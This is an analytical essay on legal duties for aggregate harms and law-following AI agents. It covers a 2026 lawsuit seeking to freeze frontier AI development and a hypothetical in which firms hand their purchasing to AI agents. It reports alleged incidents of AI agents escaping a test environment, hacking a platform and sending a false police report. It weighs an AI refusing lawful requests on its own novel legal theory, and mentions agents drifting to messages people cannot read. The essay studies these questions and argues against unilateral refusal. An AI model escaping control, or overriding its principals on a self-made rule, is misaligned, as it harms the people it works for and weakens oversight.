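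The court held that none of the four women had standing to bring the climate claim. Its test for individuals is strict, requiring that a person be exposed to especially intense effects of climate change and have a pressing need for protection. It allowed the association to sue because the association was lawfully established, had protection against climate change as its purpose, and represented people whom climate change threatened. The court thought that climate litigation was too large and complex for individuals, and that future generations would have little protection if only individuals could sue. Dutch law also lets organisations sue for a general interest, so Greenpeace could bring its nitrogen case without owning any of the affected heathland.

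This combination suits aggregate harms well because it gives the victims somebody who can sue and keeps a small contributor from avoiding responsibility on the grounds that its share of the total is small. But the duty falls on the state, and neither *Held* nor *KlimaSeniorinnen* required individual drivers or farmers to emit less.

### The suit to halt frontier AI development

On 12 November 2026, four American nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in a state court in San Francisco. They want an injunction barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best on that day. They also want to stop AI systems from autonomously running research into more capable ones, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026).

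Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with an incident in July, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and hacked another company's platform. It also alleges that AI agents entered an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. It quotes the companies' leaders on the danger, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who estimated a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly".

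The claim rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans any business practice that is unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. Under the "unlawful" limb, a plaintiff can rely on a breach of almost any other law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the complaint calls unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves recursively;
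- trying to build AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence;
- releasing advanced systems that could cause a catastrophe;
- releasing systems that break into other people's computers;
- releasing systems that their developers may be unable to control.

Hacking is plainly illegal when a person does it. The plaintiffs will find it harder to name a law against the other four, and may have to rely largely on their argument that the conduct is a public nuisance.

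*Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) reports that the complaint also relies on the "unfair" limb, which could reach conduct that no other law forbids. The California Supreme Court confirmed in *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999) that a practice can be unfair without being unlawful, unless the legislature has specifically permitted it. The state's courts haven't agreed on a test for cases that don't involve competitors. Some weigh the harm against the practice's usefulness, some require a link to a policy that the legislature has already adopted, and some ask whether the injury was substantial and whether people could have avoided it. A court that weighed harm against usefulness could, in principle, consider the combined effect of many similar practices.

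Federal standing rules don't bind California's courts, but the state has its own limit on who may sue under the statute. Until 2004, anybody could sue on behalf of the public, and some lawyers used this to extract settlements from small businesses over trivial breaches. Voters then approved Proposition 64, which requires a private plaintiff to have suffered an injury in fact and lost money or property because of the practice. The attorney general and some local prosecutors can still sue without showing any loss.

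An organisation can meet this test more easily in California's courts than in federal court. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California Inc* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that the staff time a doctors' association had spent fighting an insurer's policy counted as a loss, provided that the association was pursuing a genuine mission it already had and that the costs didn't come from the lawsuit itself. The Irreplaceable Education Fund says that it moved resources from other work to deal with AI risks. That may be enough in state court in San Francisco, though a federal court would probably reject it after the mifepristone case.

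Plaintiffs in a suit about human extinction argue from the risk to everyone's life, so it is slightly absurd for their standing to depend on a diverted budget of a few months of staff time. But relying on the diverted budget spares them from having to show that the danger threatens them more than anyone else.

They face larger problems on the remedy. Hetzscholdt finds much of their evidence persuasive but considers the case for this injunction much weaker. He notes that society allows aircraft and medicines whose behaviour nobody can predict with certainty, as long as people can manage the risks. California judges may also decline a claim under this statute if it would require them to set complex economic policy. The companies could argue that such policy is a job for Congress. Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that the Democrats who have just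 won control of Congress want to regulate AI.

As of 13 November, Bot Mutiny had found no response from any defendant and no ruling. It also mentions a separate suit that accuses four of the companies of illegally agreeing to slow AI development.

The San Francisco case targets five groups of developers and mainly concerns AI that escapes human control. It has little to do with diffuse delegation, since a firm that lawfully hands its purchasing to an AI agent that follows instructions does none of the five things on the list. But the case will test whether a court can use a general ban on unfair practices to stop conduct that no specific law forbids.

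### Duties that no court will hear

A court that dismisses a case for lack of standing hasn't decided that the defendant acted lawfully. The Supreme Court never ruled on Frothingham's argument that the grants were unconstitutional.

The US Constitution says that nobody may serve in Congress while holding an office under the United States. In the early 1970s, about 130 members of Congress also belonged to the military reserves, and a group of reservists who opposed the Vietnam War sued. A trial judge agreed with them that a reserve commission was such an office. In *Schlesinger v. Reservists Committee to Stop the War* (1974), the Supreme Court dismissed the case because the group's interest was the same as every other citizen's. The ban is still in the Constitution, and a member of Congress can violate it even if nobody can sue.

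O'Keefe and colleagues point out that many rules for the executive branch are unlikely ever to reach a court, but government lawyers still have to interpret them. The paper also contrasts Holmes's "bad man", who cares only about what will happen to him if he breaks a rule, with a person who takes what the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart called the "internal point of view" and uses the rule as a guide to conduct. An agent that treated the lack of a plaintiff as permission would be much closer to the bad man, and to the AI henchman that O'Keefe and colleagues want to avoid.

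Suppose the Pentagon asks an AI agent to prepare a reserve commission for a sitting senator. An agent that interprets the law itself would consider the text, its history and the trial judge's reasoning, and would refuse if it concluded that the commission was an office. The Supreme Court's decision on standing wouldn't affect that conclusion.

For an agent that predicts courts, the answer depends on what it predicts. It might estimate the chance that a court will ever rule against the commission:

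chance of an adverse ruling = chance that a court decides the question × chance that it then finds a breach

If the first chance is 2% and the second is 80%, their product is 1.6%, and almost any agent would go ahead. But the agent could instead consider only how likely a court would be to find the act illegal if a proper plaintiff appeared. That chance is 80%, so an agent that refuses any act more likely than not to be illegal would refuse.

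The second question is better. O'Keefe and colleagues would not let an agent count on hidden evidence or a pardon, because these change the outcome of a case without affecting whether the conduct was legal. A missing plaintiff has the same effect, even though nobody has improperly kept her away.

The better question is still hard to answer when courts never reach an issue, because the agent has few rulings to base a prediction on. It could use the published opinions of attorneys general and other government lawyers, and so still rely on a human authority. But these lawyers work for the government whose duties they interpret, and may be lenient. Where they have written nothing, the agent has to interpret the law on its own, which makes the two methods nearly the same.

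Courts arguably leave some questions to politics on purpose, but if a million copies of one model all adopt the same reading of an untested clause, its developer will in effect have settled a question that judges refused to decide. O'Keefe and colleagues raise the related worry that a single trial judge could change the behaviour of every law-following AI at once. They suggest giving such disputes to a panel of judges chosen at random from across the country, but that wouldn't help where nobody has standing to sue.

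The objection is a good reason for caution when a duty is doubtful, and the agent could tell its principal about the problem and carry on. The objection is much weaker when the text is clear, because an agent that follows a rule isn't forcing anyone else to obey it, and the principal can still ask a person to do the work.

None of this creates legal duties. If no law makes a contributor answerable for the total harm, even a plaintiff with perfect standing would lose, and an agent that reads the law more carefully still won't find such a duty. The usual lack of private plaintiffs also matters less than it seems for the rules on wheat, opioids and mortgages, because the government can enforce those itself.

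Suppose a law-following AI runs one of 10,000 boats on a lake. A statute forbids boat owners to empty waste tanks into the water, but the state never prosecutes, and no resident can sue because all residents suffer equally. An AI that reads the law itself, or asks how a court would rule if it heard the case, would not empty its tank. An AI that considers only the likelihood of a judgment would. If the statute only required the environment ministry to keep the lake clean, all three AIs would empty their tanks, even if every resident had standing to sue the ministry.

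## One AI delegation tested against each doctrine

The table compares ten of the rules described so far. Standing has no row because it determines who may sue and creates no duty.

| Rule | Who is bound | What triggers the duty | Who measures the total | Smallest contribution that counts | Does the single act become unlawful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US wheat quota | Farmer | Planting more than the farm's allotment | Agriculture Secretary | Six acres, by the 1941 harvest | Yes, if the farmer keeps the excess without paying |
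| NEPA | Federal agency | A major federal action | The agency | No fixed size, but some small projects are excluded | No |
| Clean Water Act budgets | Discharger with a permit | The limit in its permit | State or EPA | No fixed size | Yes, above the limit |
| New Jersey's Environmental Justice Law | State department and applicant | A burden above the benchmark | State department | Any addition to an adverse stressor | Yes, without a permit, which the department must usually refuse |
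| EU habitats rule in the Netherlands | Permit authority and applicant | A possible significant effect, alone or combined | Government, with a computer model | 0.005 mol per hectare per year | Yes, without a permit |
| Public nuisance | Anyone who contributes | Unreasonable interference with a public right | A court, usually afterwards | No fixed size | Sometimes |
| EU test for beer contracts | Supplier and buyer | A closed market and a significant contribution | Court or competition authority | A supplier with more than about 5% of the market | The exclusive promise becomes void |
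| Dodd-Frank designation | Designated financial company | The Council's finding | The Council | A company that could threaten the system by itself | No |
| UK mortgage limit until 2025 | Lender | More than 15% high loans | Each lender, for its own loans | Small lenders are exempt | Yes for the lender, but the loan stays valid |
| EU duties on systemic risk | Very large platforms and providers of the most advanced models | Number of users, or the model's capabilities | The company, for its own service or model | No fixed size for each use | No |

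### The 6,000th firm

One of the 10,000 firms asks its AI agent to take over all its purchasing. The firm makes 0.01% of the industry's purchasing decisions, so its choice changes almost nothing by itself. But in this example, 5,999 other firms have already delegated all of theirs, and the AI has this information. Granting the request would bring the delegated share of the industry's purchasing decisions to 60%, the point at which no firm can find people able to take the decisions back.

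Under present law, a law-following AI would accept the firm's request. Most rules in the table cover one subject, such as wheat, a river or home loans. NEPA applies only when a federal agency acts, and Dodd-Frank designation covers only financial companies. The EU AI Act might require the provider to assess the loss of human buyers, but the request would still be lawful. Only public nuisance and competition law are general enough to apply to purchasing without a new statute, and neither obviously covers a loss of human control.

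A legislature could copy one of the other rules. The US Congress would probably have the power to do so, because buying supplies is commerce and Filburn's case shows that a tiny share is no defence. A limit on how firms carry out purchases they already make would be easier to defend than an order to hire people, which would resemble the order to buy health insurance.

The AI's duties would depend on which rule the legislature copied. New Jersey's law blocks newcomers, so with a benchmark of 50%, the AI would accept the 5,000th firm and refuse the 5,001st. The early firms would keep their savings while the others competed with higher costs, so every firm would have a strong reason to delegate before the industry reached 50%.

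A copy of the habitats rule would be stricter. An authority could approve a delegation only if no reasonable scientific doubt remained that it would be harmless in combination with the others. Nobody knows where a real tipping point would be, so the AI might have to refuse almost everyone from the start.

Rules modeled on NEPA and Dodd-Frank wouldn't make the AI refuse. The NEPA rule would produce a study of the other 5,999 delegations, and the Dodd-Frank rule would put a large provider under supervision.

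### A limit modelled on mortgages

A rule like the original British mortgage limit could let each firm delegate at most 60% of its purchasing decisions in a year. A firm that makes 12,000 purchases could hand over 7,200. The AI would accept those and refuse the 7,201st. It would need only the firm's own records, as long as they included decisions that the firm had delegated to other companies' agents. Because the firms are equal in size, the rule also limits the total:

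10,000 firms × 0.01% of decisions each × 60% delegated = 60% of the industry's decisions

That is exactly the danger point, so a regulator would want a margin of safety. If each firm could delegate at most 50%, the industry could not exceed 50%.

The regulator would also have to define what counts as a decision. If it counted orders, a firm could leave 4,800 orders for paper and cleaning products to its staff and give the AI every large contract. Counting by value, as Ireland does with loans, would prevent this. Quick approvals would be harder to address. If an employee approved each of the AI's choices in two seconds, the firm would report them as human decisions, but the employee would learn little about buying. Mortgage regulators have an easier job because a loan's size and the borrower's income are on the application form.

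Britain has since moved to a limit on the whole market, but for purchasing a limit on each firm seems better. A market limit of 50% would let half of the firms, 5,000 of them, delegate all their purchasing and keep no buyers, as long as the other half delegated none. A limit on each firm keeps some people at every firm who know how to buy.

### The provider's network under the brewery test

The EU's test for beer contracts could apply to the provider directly if its 3,500 customers had promised to use no other company's purchasing agent. A court would first define the market. If that market was AI purchasing agents and firms had delegated 60% of all purchasing decisions, the provider's share would be about 58% (35 ÷ 60), far above the 30% limit for the exemption. The promises could then be void if they kept competitors out.

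But competition law protects rival suppliers. A ruling against the provider would let a firm buy another company's AI agent, and people would still make the same share of decisions. If the firms could all leave on a month's notice, competitors could probably enter the market anyway, and the contracts would remain valid.

A legislature could adapt the test by asking whether the delegations shut out people instead of competitors. At 60%, firms can no longer return to human buyers, so the first condition is met. The provider's 35% exceeds the 5% threshold, so its contribution is significant. All 3,500 of its delegations would fail the test, including one by a firm with 0.01% of the decisions. A similar firm whose provider had 4% could keep its AI agent.

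The adapted test has some appeal because it would put pressure on a company large enough to make a difference. Without this provider's customers, the total would fall from 60% to 25%. But the test would miss 15 providers with 4% each, which together also reach 60%. It would also come too late if a court applied it only after the firms had dismissed their buyers, because all 3,500 firms would have to look for experienced buyers at once and there wouldn't be enough.

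### No law protects human control as a total

These limits are hypothetical because no law now requires anyone to protect the total amount of human control over decisions. Some laws protect human involvement in individual decisions. The EU's data protection regulation, for example, gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to certain fully automated decisions, such as an automatic refusal of credit. That right protects individual loan applicants, but it does not require anyone to track how many loan decisions people still make.

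Nannini and colleagues explain that how EU law treats an agent depends on its field, its external actions and whose rights those actions affect. An agent that processes invoices and triggers payments falls under data protection law, but it is high-risk under the AI Act only if it assesses creditworthiness. The number of other firms using similar agents does not affect how the law treats it.

Markets probably won't correct this. Reid and colleagues point out that fully automated arrangements may outcompete those that include people because they are faster and more efficient. People's losses, such as the dignity of work or the ability to direct their own lives, are not economic, so companies barely count them when assessing risk. The paper also notes that some harms have "no decisive contributor" against whom a victim could seek a remedy, and leaves open whether existing legal doctrines could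 deal with these harms.

A new law would have to specify which decisions matter. Human control has no natural unit, and no critical load that can be estimated as ecologists do for nitrogen. A country could hand most purchasing decisions to AI without much danger, but handing over far fewer decisions about elections or policing would be serious. Legislators would probably have to set separate limits for different fields.

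### What the AI and its provider can see

An AI agent that buys for one firm has access to that firm's orders. It has no information about what the other 9,999 firms have delegated unless somebody supplies it. The provider can count its own customers' delegations and put the figure in the standing instructions that each copy of the model receives.

Even with this figure, the provider couldn't tell whether AI makes more than 60% of the industry's purchasing decisions. If all 3,500 customers have delegated everything, AI makes at least 35% of those decisions. The other 6,500 firms may have delegated everything or nothing, so the total could be anywhere between 35% and 100%.

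Reid and colleagues describe a similar gap in monitoring agents on the open internet. No single platform mediates all the interactions between participants, so nobody can watch the whole population of agents. Organisations could pool their observations, but methods for doing this are at an early stage.

A provider may also prefer not to know the total, because knowledge counts against a contributor in public nuisance law. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) expect a similar temptation among businesses that deal with unidentified AI agents, because checking an agent's identity costs money and a business that never checks can say it didn't know. They conclude that the law should require the check. A duty to report delegations would also remove the advantage of not counting them.

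### One contributor or 3,500

Even with a complete count, somebody would have to decide which contributions to group together. Each firm's AI agent has a 0.01% share if it is counted separately, but all the copies of the provider's model have a 35% share if they are counted as one contributor. The law hasn't settled which way of counting is right.

Arbel and colleagues say the answer depends on the purpose of the count. Finding who should pay for a harm requires connecting each AI's action to a human or a company, which they call "thin" identity. On that approach, 3,500 agents act for 3,500 firms. Using penalties to influence the agents themselves also requires identifying the agents that share goals, which they call "thick" identity.

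They illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Anna always gets the blame for what Betty does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty, so the law has to treat the twins separately. If both are happy as long as either one gets what she wants, punishing only one won't deter them, so the law has to treat them as a single agent and punish both.

Copies of a purchasing model could fit either description. Copies working for competing firms each try to get low prices for their own firm, so in this respect their goals differ. But the provider trained them the same way, and they may share a tendency to suggest that firms delegate more work. If that tendency caused much of the delegation, it would make sense to treat the copies as one contributor.

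*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) groups agents by the source of their authority. It calls an agent and all the agents whose authority derives from it a "collection". A firm's purchasing agent and the copies it creates to compare suppliers would be one collection. Two firms' agents would belong to separate collections, because each firm authorizes its own agent. The paper points out that a company must register a new subsidiary, whereas an AI agent can create other agents without any registration or record of their authority.

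The choice can change the numbers a lot. Reid and colleagues report that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million agents, but security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind them, or roughly 88 agents per person.

For diffuse delegation, the provider seems the most useful party to regulate. It is already a legal person, it can change every copy of its model at once, and it has at least a partial count of the delegated decisions. Regulating the provider would also avoid the question of whether its model is one agent or many.

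The question still matters for how an AI should reason. Copies that receive the same information will usually give the same answer, so if one accepts a firm's request, the others will probably accept similar requests. An agent that considers only its own 0.01% therefore underestimates the effect of its reasoning. But these wider consequences don't make the request unlawful.

### Splitting cash deposits

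Some laws already count many small acts together if one person commits them all. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government. If a bank knows that several deposits on the same day are for the same person, it must add them together. Federal law also forbids people to split a transaction to avoid the report, even if they earned the money honestly.

In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), a gambler who owed a casino $160,000 went from bank to bank buying cashier's cheques, each for less than $10,000. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction because the government hadn't proved that he knew splitting the purchases was illegal. Congress removed the need to prove that knowledge the same year, but prosecutors must still prove that the person meant to avoid the bank's reporting requirement.

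This ban is easier to apply than a rule on aggregate harm, because one person controls all the deposits and knows the total. But it covers only that person's deposits. If 10,000 strangers each deposit $9,000 on the same day, nobody has split a deposit, even though banks take in $90 million.

A similar law on delegation could stop a firm from splitting its purchasing into ten small delegations to stay below a threshold. It could also treat the provider's 3,500 contracts as one course of conduct, as US regulators may do when one company buys many small competitors, but it couldn't add up the choices of 10,000 independent firms.

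An AI that sees only part of a plan can also miss a violation of the ban. A law-following AI would refuse to split $30,000 into four deposits of $7,500 to avoid a report. But if the customer gave each deposit to a different copy of the AI, every copy would see an ordinary transaction. To detect the plan, copies working for the same customer would need to share records, which is much easier than sharing them across an industry.

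### The case for a bold reading

Suppose the AI looks for a legal ground to refuse the 6,000th firm and chooses public nuisance, which can cover lawful conduct and small contributions. It could argue that the public has a right to institutions that people can still direct, and that losing an industry's human buyers interferes with that right. Because the AI knows this delegation will bring the total to the danger point, it would conclude that it must refuse.

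The claimed right is by far the weakest part of this argument. Courts have recognised public rights in highways, waterways and public health, but the Oklahoma court refused to extend nuisance even to opioids. An agent that predicts rulings would give the claim a very low chance of success, so only an agent that relies on its own interpretation could reach this point in the argument.

Still, the common law has grown through arguments of this kind. Judge Sawyer ruled against the gold mines although California's highest court had accepted their objection in a similar case. O'Keefe and colleagues think legal systems probably need some disobedience to evolve. Kolt and colleagues warn that AI systems that never contested established interpretations might cause even harder problems than systems that sometimes did.

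Timing supports the bold reading too. Legislatures often respond to a technology only after it has caused harm. Wrongly refusing is usually a better mistake for the AI than wrongly accepting, because it is easier to reverse. The firm can ask somebody else or wait for a court to correct a wrong refusal, but the industry may be unable to go back after a wrong acceptance.

### The case against it

This argument from reversibility would justify too many refusals. Almost any widespread technology might have an irreversible effect, so an AI that refused on such grounds could refuse to help with most widespread technologies. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that agents that readily acted on radically unorthodox legal conclusions could threaten the stability of the legal order.

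Lawyers also make unorthodox arguments, and Kolt and colleagues suggest that professional rules against frivolous claims could be a model for AI. American lawyers may argue in good faith for extending the law, but they put the argument to a judge, who can reject it, and the other side can reply. An AI that refuses acts on its own argument before the firm has had a chance to respond.

Scale makes this worse. A human buyer who refused an assignment because of an unusual theory of nuisance would inconvenience one employer, but a model that adopted the theory would refuse thousands of firms on the same day, and a widely used model could refuse millions of people. O'Keefe and colleagues observe in their workshop report that following the law requires choices about interpretation and values, and that society would have to be comfortable with AI making those choices automatically on a large scale.

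*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) examines the worry that a single algorithm will make all decisions of one kind, such as hiring or lending, and concludes that critics have overstated the problem. It gives reasons to doubt that a single algorithm makes it more likely that some people will be shut out everywhere, but finds more force in the objection that using different algorithms has informational advantages. This objection also applies when every AI model refuses a delegation, because people then have no results from models that accepted it and can't find out whether the refusals were necessary.

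A firm that one provider refuses can turn to a competitor, so a refusal works mainly when the provider dominates the market or the other providers adopt the same reading. In both cases, a few companies would be making policy for an industry.

No one has given them a mandate to do that. Kolt and colleagues warn that letting AI systems choose which laws to follow could undermine the equal application of law and eventually erode the rule of law. Kolt adds that AI agents increasingly help to write the law meant to control them, which makes the process circular. An AI that created a new duty and then enforced it would make the process even more circular.

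Another problem with the bold reading is that, by refusing in order to preserve human control, the AI would take a decision away from the people who run the firm. The claimed public right also has very little support, so the case against the bold reading is stronger than the case for it.

### Rules that a provider adds

A provider worried about delegation can train its model to follow the provider's own rule, without needing to extend the law. Kolt and colleagues give examples of providers' rules that already go beyond the law. OpenAI's published specification requires its models to comply with applicable law, but also ranks other rules and instructions in a "chain of command". Anthropic's original constitution for its model Claude drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service.

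A published rule against taking over the last human-run part of a firm's purchasing would be more honest than a refusal based on nuisance, because the provider would take responsibility for the policy. Customers could read the rule before signing a contract, and the public could criticise it.

Such a rule would still be less legitimate than a law. Kolt and colleagues complain that companies usually write these documents with little public input and don't disclose important choices. A provider with 35% of an industry's decisions would have considerable power over its customers, even if it had good reasons for its rule. The case for a private rule is strongest when the rule is narrow, public and easy for a legislature to replace.

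### Telling the firm

The AI could instead accept the request and warn the firm that AI already makes nearly 60% of the industry's purchasing decisions and that experienced buyers are becoming hard to hire.

This has a better legal basis than refusing. In American agency law, an agent must make reasonable efforts to share facts that its principal would want to know, unless doing so would breach a superior duty to someone else. Kolt and colleagues note that agents must sometimes also ask their principals for clarification. An AI agent isn't a legal agent in the full sense, but a developer could design it to follow the same rule. The provider would have to keep each customer's business confidential, which it could do by disclosing only the industry's total.

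The firm remains free to ignore the warning, and it may have good reasons to. Suppose two experienced buyers cost it $150,000 a year. The AI service has a one-in-fifty chance each year of failing or becoming much more expensive, which would cost the firm $5 million if it had no buyers. Keeping them is therefore worth an average of $100,000 a year, less than they cost, so the firm lets them go.

Other firms might also benefit from those buyers, by hiring them or learning from them in a crisis. If that benefit is worth another $80,000 a year, the buyers are worth $180,000 to the industry and cost only $150,000 in salaries. The industry would be better off if the firm kept them, but a fully informed firm would still dismiss them because they are worth only $100,000 to the firm itself. Warnings help firms that have overlooked a risk to themselves, but do much less about a risk that mostly falls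 on others.

### Keeping a way back

An AI agent can also make it easier for people to take over later. It could keep a current list of suppliers, record why it accepted each price and write instructions that a new employee could follow. This is ordinary good work, which the agent could do without special permission unless the firm had told it not to.

Good records may become harder to keep as more agents deal with each other. Reid and colleagues describe "legibility collapse", in which agents' messages to each other gradually shift from natural language to more efficient formats that people can't read. They suggest requiring an explanation that people can understand whenever one agent hands work to another, although the explanation may not reflect the agent's actual reasoning.

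Records don't preserve skill, so some people would also have to keep buying. If every firm left a tenth of its orders to people, AI would still make 90% of the decisions, far beyond the danger point in the example. A tenth might be enough in a real industry if a few experienced buyers could train others quickly. Firms could test this by having their staff take over all purchasing for a week each year. A firm whose staff couldn't manage would find out while it could still hire people.

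### Reporting the total

The agents could report to their provider how many decisions each firm had delegated, and the provider could pass the total to a regulator. If every provider did this, the regulator could replace the 35% to 100% range with a single figure. These totals would be much like the loan reports that made the British mortgage limit enforceable.

A loyal agent couldn't send these reports secretly, because they concern its principal's business. The provider would have to put the reporting in its contract, or a law would have to require it. A firm might object that a provider with data on 3,500 competitors could misuse that data, so the reports should contain only the number of decisions and their total value, without suppliers' names or prices.

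Arbel and colleagues propose a system that might help. They would create "algorithmic corporations", companies that humans own and AI agents run, and list them in a public registry. The registry could record what each agent may do, such as commit its company to spending up to $10,000 in a particular market until a certain date. They designed the system mainly to establish who is responsible when an AI causes harm. The registry would also let the regulator see how much authority companies had given to AI agents, though the regulator would still need reports on how many decisions the agents made.

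Reporting would let a legislature see the total approaching 60% and decide whether to set a limit, though it wouldn't by itself prevent the 6,000th delegation. It could begin well before anyone agreed on what the limit should be.
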